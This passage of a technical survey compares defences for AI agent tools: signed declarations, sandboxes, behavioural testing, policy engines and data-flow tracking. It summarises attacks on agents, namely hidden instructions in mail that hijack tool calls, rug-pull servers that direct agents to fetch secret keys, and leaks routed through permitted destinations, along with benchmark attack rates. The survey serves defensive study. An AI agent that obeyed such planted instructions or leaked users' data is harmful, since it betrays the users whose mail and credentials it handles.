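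If the Meeting Summariser ran this way, installing the new program in case 3 would change the measurement. The client could then refuse to connect, and the calendar and mail services could refuse to release data to the new program. However, every legitimate bug fix would also change the measurement, so somebody would have to review each release promptly. An attested program could also load new instructions after it starts, and the initial measurement wouldn't cover them.

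Attested programs can rarely be traced to their source code. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments on Intel and AMD processors. For 88 of them, the developers hadn't published the source code, a reference to compare it with, or both. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and matched the measurement for ten, three of them only with information that the developers hadn't published. The other 105 deployments (91%) can prove which program they are running, but outsiders can't confirm what source code it came from.

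Some causes are easy to fix, such as build software that writes the current time into the program. The researchers also interviewed 12 developers, and only one called reproducibility a priority.

"Attestation" can also mean much weaker evidence. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) is a proposal in which a server publishes a signed document about itself for host applications to check. Under the proposal, admitting a server "MUST NOT be read as authorizing all its tools".

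### Restricting where a tool can send data

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever its code tries to do, so a sandbox that kept Daily Wallpaper out of the Documents folder would stop the attack even if the client never detected the new code.

Suppose the Meeting Summariser's provider offered a version that ran on the user's machine, in a sandbox that allowed connections only to the calendar and mail services. The new program could no longer reach the outside address, and it couldn't mail the messages out because its credential lacks `mail.send`. The sandbox and the declared scopes each block a route that the other leaves open. A provider could list the permitted destinations in the signed declaration next to the scopes.

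Restricting a tool's destinations works less well when a permitted destination can receive data that it shouldn't have. Aun and colleagues tested MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts a tool's files, programs and internet destinations. In its strongest setting, it blocked every direct transfer to a server that wasn't permitted. But in every trial, a signed tool for reading scanned documents kept data from one call and hid it in a later request to its usual text-recognition service. For example, a salary sheet could reach a service that was supposed to see only invoices.

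The researchers then generated 91 variants of the hidden code. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 variants that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that used a permitted destination.

Their remedy is to run each call in fresh copies of the tool and give each copy only the data that its destination may see, so hidden code can still run but has no extra data to leak. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this method, while the alternatives they tested leaked data in 5.9–74.5% of runs. Someone must label the user's data by sensitivity and control the machine that runs the tool, so the method can't protect data that a provider's remote server already holds. Aun and colleagues also exclude harmful commands to a permitted destination. This seems to include the blind copy in postmark-mcp, because Postmark was entitled to see each message and followed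 an instruction to send it to one more person.

### Comparing declared and observed behaviour

Another approach is to run the tool and see what it does. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, describe a system from July 2026 that collects four levels of evidence about a tool before anyone uses it:

| Level | Source | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Descriptions and other documentation | Anything the provider leaves out |
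| L1 | The tool's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a connection | The purpose of each request |
| L2 | A trial run with imitation services in place of real ones | Code that the trial doesn't trigger |
| L3 | Analysis of the source code | Whether the tool ever uses a given piece of code |

ToolGuardian compares the description from L0 with the effects it observes at L2. If a tool contacts a server or changes data without declaring it, the system records a mismatch. Separate rules then determine whether the system rejects the tool, restricts it, issues a warning or admits it. Ravindran and Deochake wrote the main version of these rules in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which a solver works out what follows from the rules and the recorded facts. The same evidence therefore always leads to the same decision, and a reviewer can see which rule caused it.

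They tested the system on 16 tools based on real open-source MCP servers. Eight were benign, and eight were malicious variants that kept the original description and functions but secretly performed actions such as uploading database records, deleting project items or misusing stored credentials. This resembles case 3, except that the testers could inspect and run the code.

The table shows how the logic rules performed as the system added each level of evidence:

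| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Benign tools rejected (of 8) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.56 |
| L0–L1 | 5 | 0 | 81% | 0.77 |
| L0–L2 | 6 | 0 | 88% | 0.86 |
| L0–L3 | 7 | 2 | 81% | 0.82 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the system misses malicious tools or rejects benign ones. With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance, because each malicious tool had the same description as its harmless original. Trial runs gave the best balance between the two kinds of error. Source analysis caught one more malicious tool but led the system to reject two benign ones, including a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen.

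Ravindran and Deochake count a restricted tool as admitted, so their accuracy figure makes the results look better than they were for users. With evidence up to L2, the system restricted all eight benign tools and the two malicious ones it failed to reject. It never admitted a benign tool without restrictions at any level. The Meeting Summariser would probably be restricted too, since even its honest version reads private mail and communicates over the internet.

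The researchers also tried replacing the logic rules with a hand-coded scoring system and with a language model. All three methods performed equally well with evidence up to L2. With source analysis added, the scoring system caught all eight malicious tools but rejected five of the eight benign ones. With only 16 tools, one decision changes accuracy by about six percentage points, so small differences between the methods mean little.

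A trial run against an imitation mail service might well have exposed postmark-mcp, because the service would have received a message with an unexpected extra recipient. Koi says its software flagged the package after a change in behaviour in version 1.0.16, though Koi has a commercial interest in promoting that software. Both checks have to run again for each new version.

Remote tools are harder to test. A client can't trace what the Meeting Summariser's server does or read its source, so without the provider's cooperation it has only L0, the level at which ToolGuardian was right half the time. An outside tester could send the server invented messages and watch for signs of a leak, such as someone using a fake password planted in one of them. But the server could recognise the test account and not leak its messages, and a provider could submit code that matches the declaration for inspection,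 then install something else. Hardware attestation would help by showing that the server is still running the inspected program.

ToolGuardian can also check a tool's actions while an agent is using it. Ravindran and Deochake tested this on 20 scenarios, and all three sets of rules made the right decision every time. They caution that there were few scenarios and that they designed them together with the rules. In one example, an agent reads records with a database tool and then updates a GitHub project with another tool. Both tools are benign, and ToolGuardian admits them, but it blocks this sequence because it could send private records to an outside service. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations from the scoring system, it allowed four workflows that it should have blocked.

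## Checking each call against a policy

The Meeting Summariser's `mail.read` scope gives it access to the whole mailbox, whichever meeting the user asks about. A runtime check can be more selective because it runs on each request separately, just before the request takes effect. Bhatt and colleagues propose adding such checks on top of ETDI's signed definitions.

### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine is software that permits or denies requests according to written rules. Bhatt and colleagues suggest two: Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose engine, and Amazon Verified Permissions, a service that uses a rule language called Cedar. In their design, the host application or the tool server first verifies the tool's definition, then sends the engine four pieces of information:

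| Element | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is acting | The Meeting Summariser, version 1.0.0 |
| Action | What it wants to do | Read mail |
| Resource | What it wants to act on | One message |
| Context | The circumstances | The user, the time, today's meeting participants |

If the engine permits the request, the host application fetches the user's access token and makes the call. Otherwise the call doesn't happen.

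Suppose the user wants the tool to read only messages from people in today's meetings. In Cedar, the rule could look like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Tool::"notes.example/meeting-summariser",
  action == Action::"readMail",
  resource
)
when { context.todaysParticipants.contains(resource.sender) };
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the tool can't read a message from the user's bank. A scope label can't express this limit because the list of participants changes every day.

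The rule works only if the list of participants is accurate. The software that queries the engine should get the list from the calendar, because a malicious tool server could add names.

The check must also happen where the sender is visible. Bhatt and colleagues' pseudo-code runs it before the host application calls the tool. But the call to the Meeting Summariser contains only the name of a meeting, so the host application can't tell which messages the server will read. The check therefore has to run between the tool server and the mailbox, either in the mail service or in a gateway, a program that all the server's requests pass through. *MAP* (2026) does this for databases. It runs outside the MCP server's process and checks the database command the server actually sends.

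Commercial products mostly check the earlier step, the agent's call to the tool. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and applies Cedar rules to each request. A gateway in this position could check the `recipients` field in version 1.1.0 of the Meeting Summariser, but not the server's later requests to the mail service.

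AWS also lets administrators write rules in ordinary language, which software converts to Cedar. Somebody still has to check the converted rules, because small differences can matter. Docker's *MCP policy reference* explains that a rule that depends on an argument doesn't match a call that leaves the argument out. As a result, the engine denies a call that needed a `permit` rule to match, but a `forbid` rule fails to block the call. Docker also omits malformed arguments from the information that rules can use. An administrator who wrote "forbid sending to outside addresses" could therefore leave a gap that "permit sending to company addresses" would not.

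The gateway and the engine can come from different companies if they share a request format. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, provides one, and Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* reports that it became final in January 2026. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, a draft by Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), extends it to MCP. Each tool definition would include a mapping from a call's arguments to a subject, action, resource and context, so that a gateway could query any compatible engine. A provider writing this mapping could leave out an argument that matters. A signature on the definition would at least make later changes to the mapping visible.

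### When two permitted calls leak data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and mails the result to a distribution list, which reveals the salaries to people who shouldn't see them. Checking each call separately doesn't catch this, because the agent has permission for every call and every tool works correctly.

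ETDI uses call stack verification, in which a separate component records the tool calls in a session and checks each new call against a list of permitted and forbidden pairs of tools. The component can also reject loops, very long chains of calls, and too many calls in a short time. If a tool with few permissions calls one with more, the component can block the call or raise an alert.

Bhatt and colleagues describe tools that call each other, as functions do in an ordinary program. In MCP, the model usually calls one tool, reads the result and then calls another, so the verifier would have to treat the sequence of calls as a chain. It would have to record the calls itself, because Cedar keeps no memory between requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for rules about the order of actions.

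The order of calls is a rough guide to where data has gone. A rule against posting to a website after reading mail would prevent a leak, but it would also block posts unrelated to the mail.

ChainCaps tracks the data instead. Each piece of data has a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. When tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the system calculates the output's budget like this:

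```text
B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)
```

Pass(t) is the most that the tool's manifest allows for its outputs. Because the system only takes intersections, a budget can shrink but never grow. If the salary file may only appear on the user's screen, the same restriction applies to any summary that includes it, so ChainCaps blocks the email.

In tests with five models on 82 tasks, ChainCaps cut the share of runs in which attacks succeeded from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. The agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. The remaining failures mostly involved scripts and shell commands, whose effects ChainCaps couldn't fully detect.

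The system can't determine which parts of the model's context were used to write an argument, so it applies the restrictions on everything the model has read to everything the model writes afterwards. On a set of difficult but harmless tasks, this caused false alarms in 45% of cases. Clearing the record between tasks reduced the figure to 20%.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) measured the difference between checking calls and tracking data. Liu built two systems that check every call against a list of grants, which specify who may do what to which resource. Both systems blocked all 18 scripted attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. A setup that relied on approval prompts and simpler checks let 11 of the attacks through when the operator approved every prompt.

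But when an agent with permission to read a sensitive note copied its text into an ordinary argument for a permitted destination, both of Liu's systems allowed the call. Adding the core of ChainCaps stopped this but also blocked one of the 25 legitimate tasks. Another remedy was to give the agent a reference to the note instead of its text, and to let the agent pass that reference only to approved destinations. This prevented the leak without blocking unrelated work, but it also stopped the agent from showing the note to a user who had asked to see it.

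### Limits based on the user's request

An administrator can't write a rule for every task in advance. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that derives the limits from the user's request.

Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. It doesn't see any mail, web pages or other outside content, so instructions hidden there can't influence it. It produces a list of capabilities, each of which permits one tool to have one kind of effect, usually a limited number of times. A capability also states where each sensitive argument must come from:

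- The user's request, or a trusted record from before the task, gives the exact value.
- A named field in the result of an earlier call supplies the value.
- The agent may choose the value freely, because it isn't sensitive.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the notes to everyone at the budget meeting. ToolFence could create a capability for one email whose recipients must come from the attendee field of the calendar entry. If a message in the mailbox contains an instruction to add an outside address and the agent follows it, the agent calls the right tool with a wrong recipient. Li and colleagues call this within-tool hijacking, and a list of permitted tools can't detect it.

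Ordinary software then checks each proposed call. It confirms that a capability covers the tool and its effect, that every sensitive argument has the right source, that the task has reached the right stage and that the capability has uses left. It reserves one use before the call runs, so an attacker can't repeat a payment by replaying the request. If the task needs a capability that the first list left out, a second isolated model reviews the request and can add it.

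Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with 11 other defences on four benchmarks. The table gives its results with the model Qwen3-max. Each pair of figures shows the rate without and with ToolFence:

| Benchmark | Source of the attack | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Content the agent reads | 21.2% → 0% | 55.2% → 62.1% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
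| ASB | Content and stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 43.4% → 56.2% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Clues spread over a long task | 76.3% → 29.4% | 35.1% → 50.3% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with ToolFence than without it, because it could return to the user's task after a blocked call. The results were similar with three other models. ToolFence had or tied for the lowest attack success rate in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could run.

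On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time per task rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, 1.63 times as long. CaMeL, an earlier defence that also stopped every AgentDojo attack, took almost 13 times as long as running without a defence and completed far fewer tasks.

The researchers also tested Llama 3.3 on ASB with parts of the system removed. Without the checks on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24%. When the list of capabilities was fixed, with no additions from the second model, attack success barely changed, but the list was too rigid and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

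ToolFence's main weakness is that its reviewing model may grant too much when an attack makes a harmful action look like a necessary step. AgentLAB's attacks do this by spreading instructions over several records. In a separate test, ToolFence let through five of 285 unauthorised proposals. All five came from a task in which the user's own request described the attacker's account as belonging to a new landlord. Checking the source of the account number couldn't help, because the number did come from the user.

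The models in these tests are old, and newer ones are harder to hijack. Liu showed malicious content to GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 sessions, and it never attempted the attacker's action. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, four attacks succeeded without runtime checks and none succeeded with them. The checks also refused 40 calls that had nothing to do with an attack, mostly over details such as a different time, title or channel name. In 13 sessions, the model failed a task that it had completed in the matching session without the checks. Liu based the permissions on a single model solution for each task and had no reviewer to add missing ones, so ToolFence would probably refuse fewer useful calls than these checks did.

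ToolFence depends on its reviewed list of tools and their effects. A signed declaration could supply part of that list, but someone other than the provider should confirm the effects. ToolFence checks only the calls that the agent makes. In case 3, the user asked for a summary, so ToolFence would permit the call and wouldn't detect the server copying the mail.

### AgentBound's manifest and sandbox

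A declaration can be wrong or dishonest, but a sandbox can restrict a local program to the permissions it declares. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) combines a declaration with a sandbox for MCP servers that run on the user's machine. The declaration, modelled on Android's permission system, lists general capabilities such as reading files, connecting to the network or running commands.

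AgentBound starts each server in a container, an isolated environment that initially has no access to anything. The user then turns the general capabilities declared in the server's manifest into specific permissions. For example, a server that declares file reading might get one folder, and a server that declares network access might get one web address. If the host application tries to add a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the server.

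This would keep Daily Wallpaper's new code out of the Documents folder, because neither the manifest nor the user had allowed access to it.

Few servers have a manifest, so the researchers built an agent that writes one from a server's source code. They ran it on 296 popular servers and sent the results for 96 of them to the developers. The paper reports 80.9% accuracy, but few developers replied. They accepted 17 manifests, rejected four and were still discussing another four, while the other 71 received no answer. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand for a more detailed comparison. The agent's manifests agreed with theirs on 96.5% of individual capabilities and matched completely for 28 servers. Most of the errors were omissions, which would stop a server from working properly rather than give it too much access.

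Bühler and colleagues then ran 14 deliberately malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks from eight, including a rug pull that told the agent to fetch secret keys from a configuration file, and some of the attacks from a ninth. It missed the attacks from the other five, which either manipulated the model directly or misused access the server was supposed to have. One changed the destination of a cryptocurrency transfer made through a different, legitimate tool. Another passed harmful commands to a database that the server needed.

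The container added up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started and an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less per operation afterwards.

AgentBound can't put the Meeting Summariser in a container because its server belongs to the provider. Even for local tools, it can't check what a program sends to a permitted address. Jiang and colleagues regard such isolation as complementary to ChainCaps, because a container can block operating-system actions that ChainCaps can't detect, while ChainCaps can track data between permitted tools.

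*Agent libOS* (2026), a later system, fixes tool schemas and the identity of each manifest before the agent makes a call, much as an ETDI client does. But a local MCP server still runs under the host's account, and Agent libOS doesn't isolate the server's code. ToolGuardian, another later system, also gathers evidence from trial runs before it admits a tool.

### Errors in the rules

Runtime checks are only as good as the information behind them. Jiang and colleagues varied the quality of the manifests that tell ChainCaps what each tool reads and where its output may go:

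| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Written naively | 27.3% | 50% |

A high blocking rate can still hide a serious gap. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, points out that a single wrong entry can be enough for an attacker. Suppose a company has M sources of confidential data, and each one's entry has an independent probability p of wrongly allowing data out. The chance of at least one opening is then:

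```text
1 − (1 − p)^M
```

With an error rate of 8%, the rules block 92% of attacks, regardless of the number of tools. But the chance that at least one attack can get through is 22% with 10 tools, three of which read confidential data, and over 99% with 200 tools, 60 of which do.

Real errors are correlated, because an author who misunderstands the policy tends to repeat the mistake. Karunanithi had 15 models write manifests for up to 28 tools each. He estimated from their errors that a 200-tool collection behaves more like five independent decisions than 60. With five decisions and the same error rate, the chance of an opening is about 35%. In a further test with 114 real MCP tools, the models' manifests blocked 89% of attacks, but nine of the 15 collections had at least one opening.

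These figures measure whether a path exists, not how often an attacker would find it. They also apply to signed declarations, because if 60 providers each write their own, their errors may be closer to independent than those of one administrator writing rules for all the tools. A second review by one competent person could therefore help more than its effect on the average error rate suggests.

### Declarations and runtime checks compared

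Simple checks add little delay if the policy engine runs nearby. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports at most 0.03 milliseconds for a local decision, compared with 53 milliseconds for another system that queries a registry in the cloud. *AgentWall* (2026) averaged 0.2 milliseconds but got one of its nine test decisions wrong. It denied a command to delete files when it should have asked the user.

Checking a call against a large set of rules takes longer. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the median decision time rose from 0.06 milliseconds with 10 policies to 17 milliseconds with 5,000, and about one decision in 20 took more than 108 milliseconds. The engine checks its rules one at a time, and the test put the matching rule last, so a better search method should help.

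| | Signed declaration | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| **Time of decision** | Before first use and when the definition changes | Before each call or data request |
| **Information available** | Provider, version, description, inputs and scopes | Arguments, user, time and, if the system records them, earlier calls |
| **Who must be trusted** | The provider, whoever vouches for its key, and the client | Whoever writes the rules, runs the engine and supplies the context |
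| **Delay per call** | Almost none after the first check | Often under 1 ms locally, tens of milliseconds remotely, and seconds if a model has to judge |
| **Speed of revocation** | Minutes to months, depending on how often clients check | The next call, once the engine has the new rule |
| **Auditability** | A lasting record of what the provider requested | A log of individual decisions, if the operator keeps one |
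| **Work for developers** | Providers list and sign scopes, and client developers add checks and prompts | Operators write and test rules, and developers send every request through the engine |
| **Result when the component fails** | A stolen key or careless approval can affect every later call | The agent stops working, or the checks disappear if the system allows calls by default |

Being able to revoke permissions is one of the clearest advantages of checking at runtime. One of Liu's systems checks permissions again after a user approves a call, so the call fails if an administrator withdrew the permission while the prompt was open. Revocation is harder in a larger system with several engines and stored copies of decisions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering and found that research on revoking capabilities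 was still weak.

Signed declarations are most useful before anyone uses the tool. An administrator can see that a calendar tool requests permission to send mail and reject it without having to predict how an agent might misuse it. The declaration also stays the same until the provider signs a new one, so reviewers at different companies can discuss it. Anyone with the provider's public key can confirm that they have the same text. Home users benefit too, because the client can enforce the list of scopes without a security team writing rules.

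Runtime checks work better when the same permission is safe in one situation and harmful in another. Emailing notes to a colleague and to a stranger both require `mail.send`, but a policy engine can allow the first and block the second. It can also respond to a new threat at the next call, without waiting for the provider to publish anything.

Those benefits require correct rules, truthful context and a check on every call. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that one route around the engine would undermine the system. They suggest certifying the clients and servers that query it, which would be a lot of work with thousands of small tools. They also expect users to find Cedar rules difficult to approve, so a client would need to summarise them. A bad summary could mislead people as easily as a bad scope label.

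### A declaration as the outer limit

The two methods fit together if the declaration sets the most a tool may ever do and the policy decides what it may do now. A call or data request succeeds only if all three of these conditions hold:

```text
1. R ⊆ G
2. G ⊆ D ∩ A ∩ U
3. the policy permits this request
```

The token must carry all the required scopes (R ⊆ G). It may carry only scopes that the provider declared, the user approved and the user's account allows. The policy can narrow this access but can't widen it. Android similarly combines a manifest with runtime permission requests.

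Suppose it is Tuesday afternoon and the user asks for notes on the day's budget meeting. The user's employer runs a gateway in front of the mail service and has adopted the rule about meeting participants:

1. The client checks the Meeting Summariser's signed definition. It matches the approved version, which lists `calendar.read` and `mail.read`.
2. The client calls the tool server with a token that carries only those two scopes.
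3. The server looks up the meeting and asks the gateway for a message from the finance director, who attended. It uses its own credential, which the mail service has limited to the same scopes.
4. The gateway confirms that the credential includes `mail.read`.
5. The gateway gets the list of today's participants from the calendar and sends it to the policy engine with the tool's identity, the action and the message's sender.
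6. The engine permits the request, and the gateway records the decision and the rule behind it.
7. The mail service releases the message, and the server uses it in the notes.

Other requests by the same server show what each layer adds:

| Request | Scopes | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message from a participant | Allowed | Permitted | Succeeds |
| Read a message from the user's bank | Allowed | Denied | Fails |
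| Send a message, when an administrator has permitted it by mistake | Not allowed | Permitted | Fails |

The policy blocks the second request even though `mail.read` covers it. In the third, the administrator's mistake does no harm because the required scope is missing. An attacker would need a gap in both layers, though one person could create both gaps by making the same mistake in each.

Case 3 remains possible but does less damage. New code on the server can still copy the finance director's message to an outside address, but it can no longer copy the rest of the mailbox that day.

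The participant list is another weak point. An outsider who sends the user an invitation for today may appear on the calendar as a participant. The tool could then read mail from that person, including any instructions hidden in it. The gateway could count only people in meetings that the user has accepted, but a busy user might accept a plausible invitation without much thought.

The gateway also has to identify the tool correctly, which it can't do if Meeting Summariser and Follow-up Mailer use the same credential. If the server has another credential that works directly with the mail service, it can bypass the gateway. The mail service could prevent this by accepting the tool's requests only through the gateway, but a home user would normally have no gateway.

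Some harm comes from the combined effect of many permitted requests. Because the participants change each day, a server that kept every message could build up a large archive of the user's correspondence over a year without breaking the rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies limiting such accumulation as one of the field's main unsolved problems. The gateway could cap the number of messages per day, but it can't make the server delete the ones it already has.
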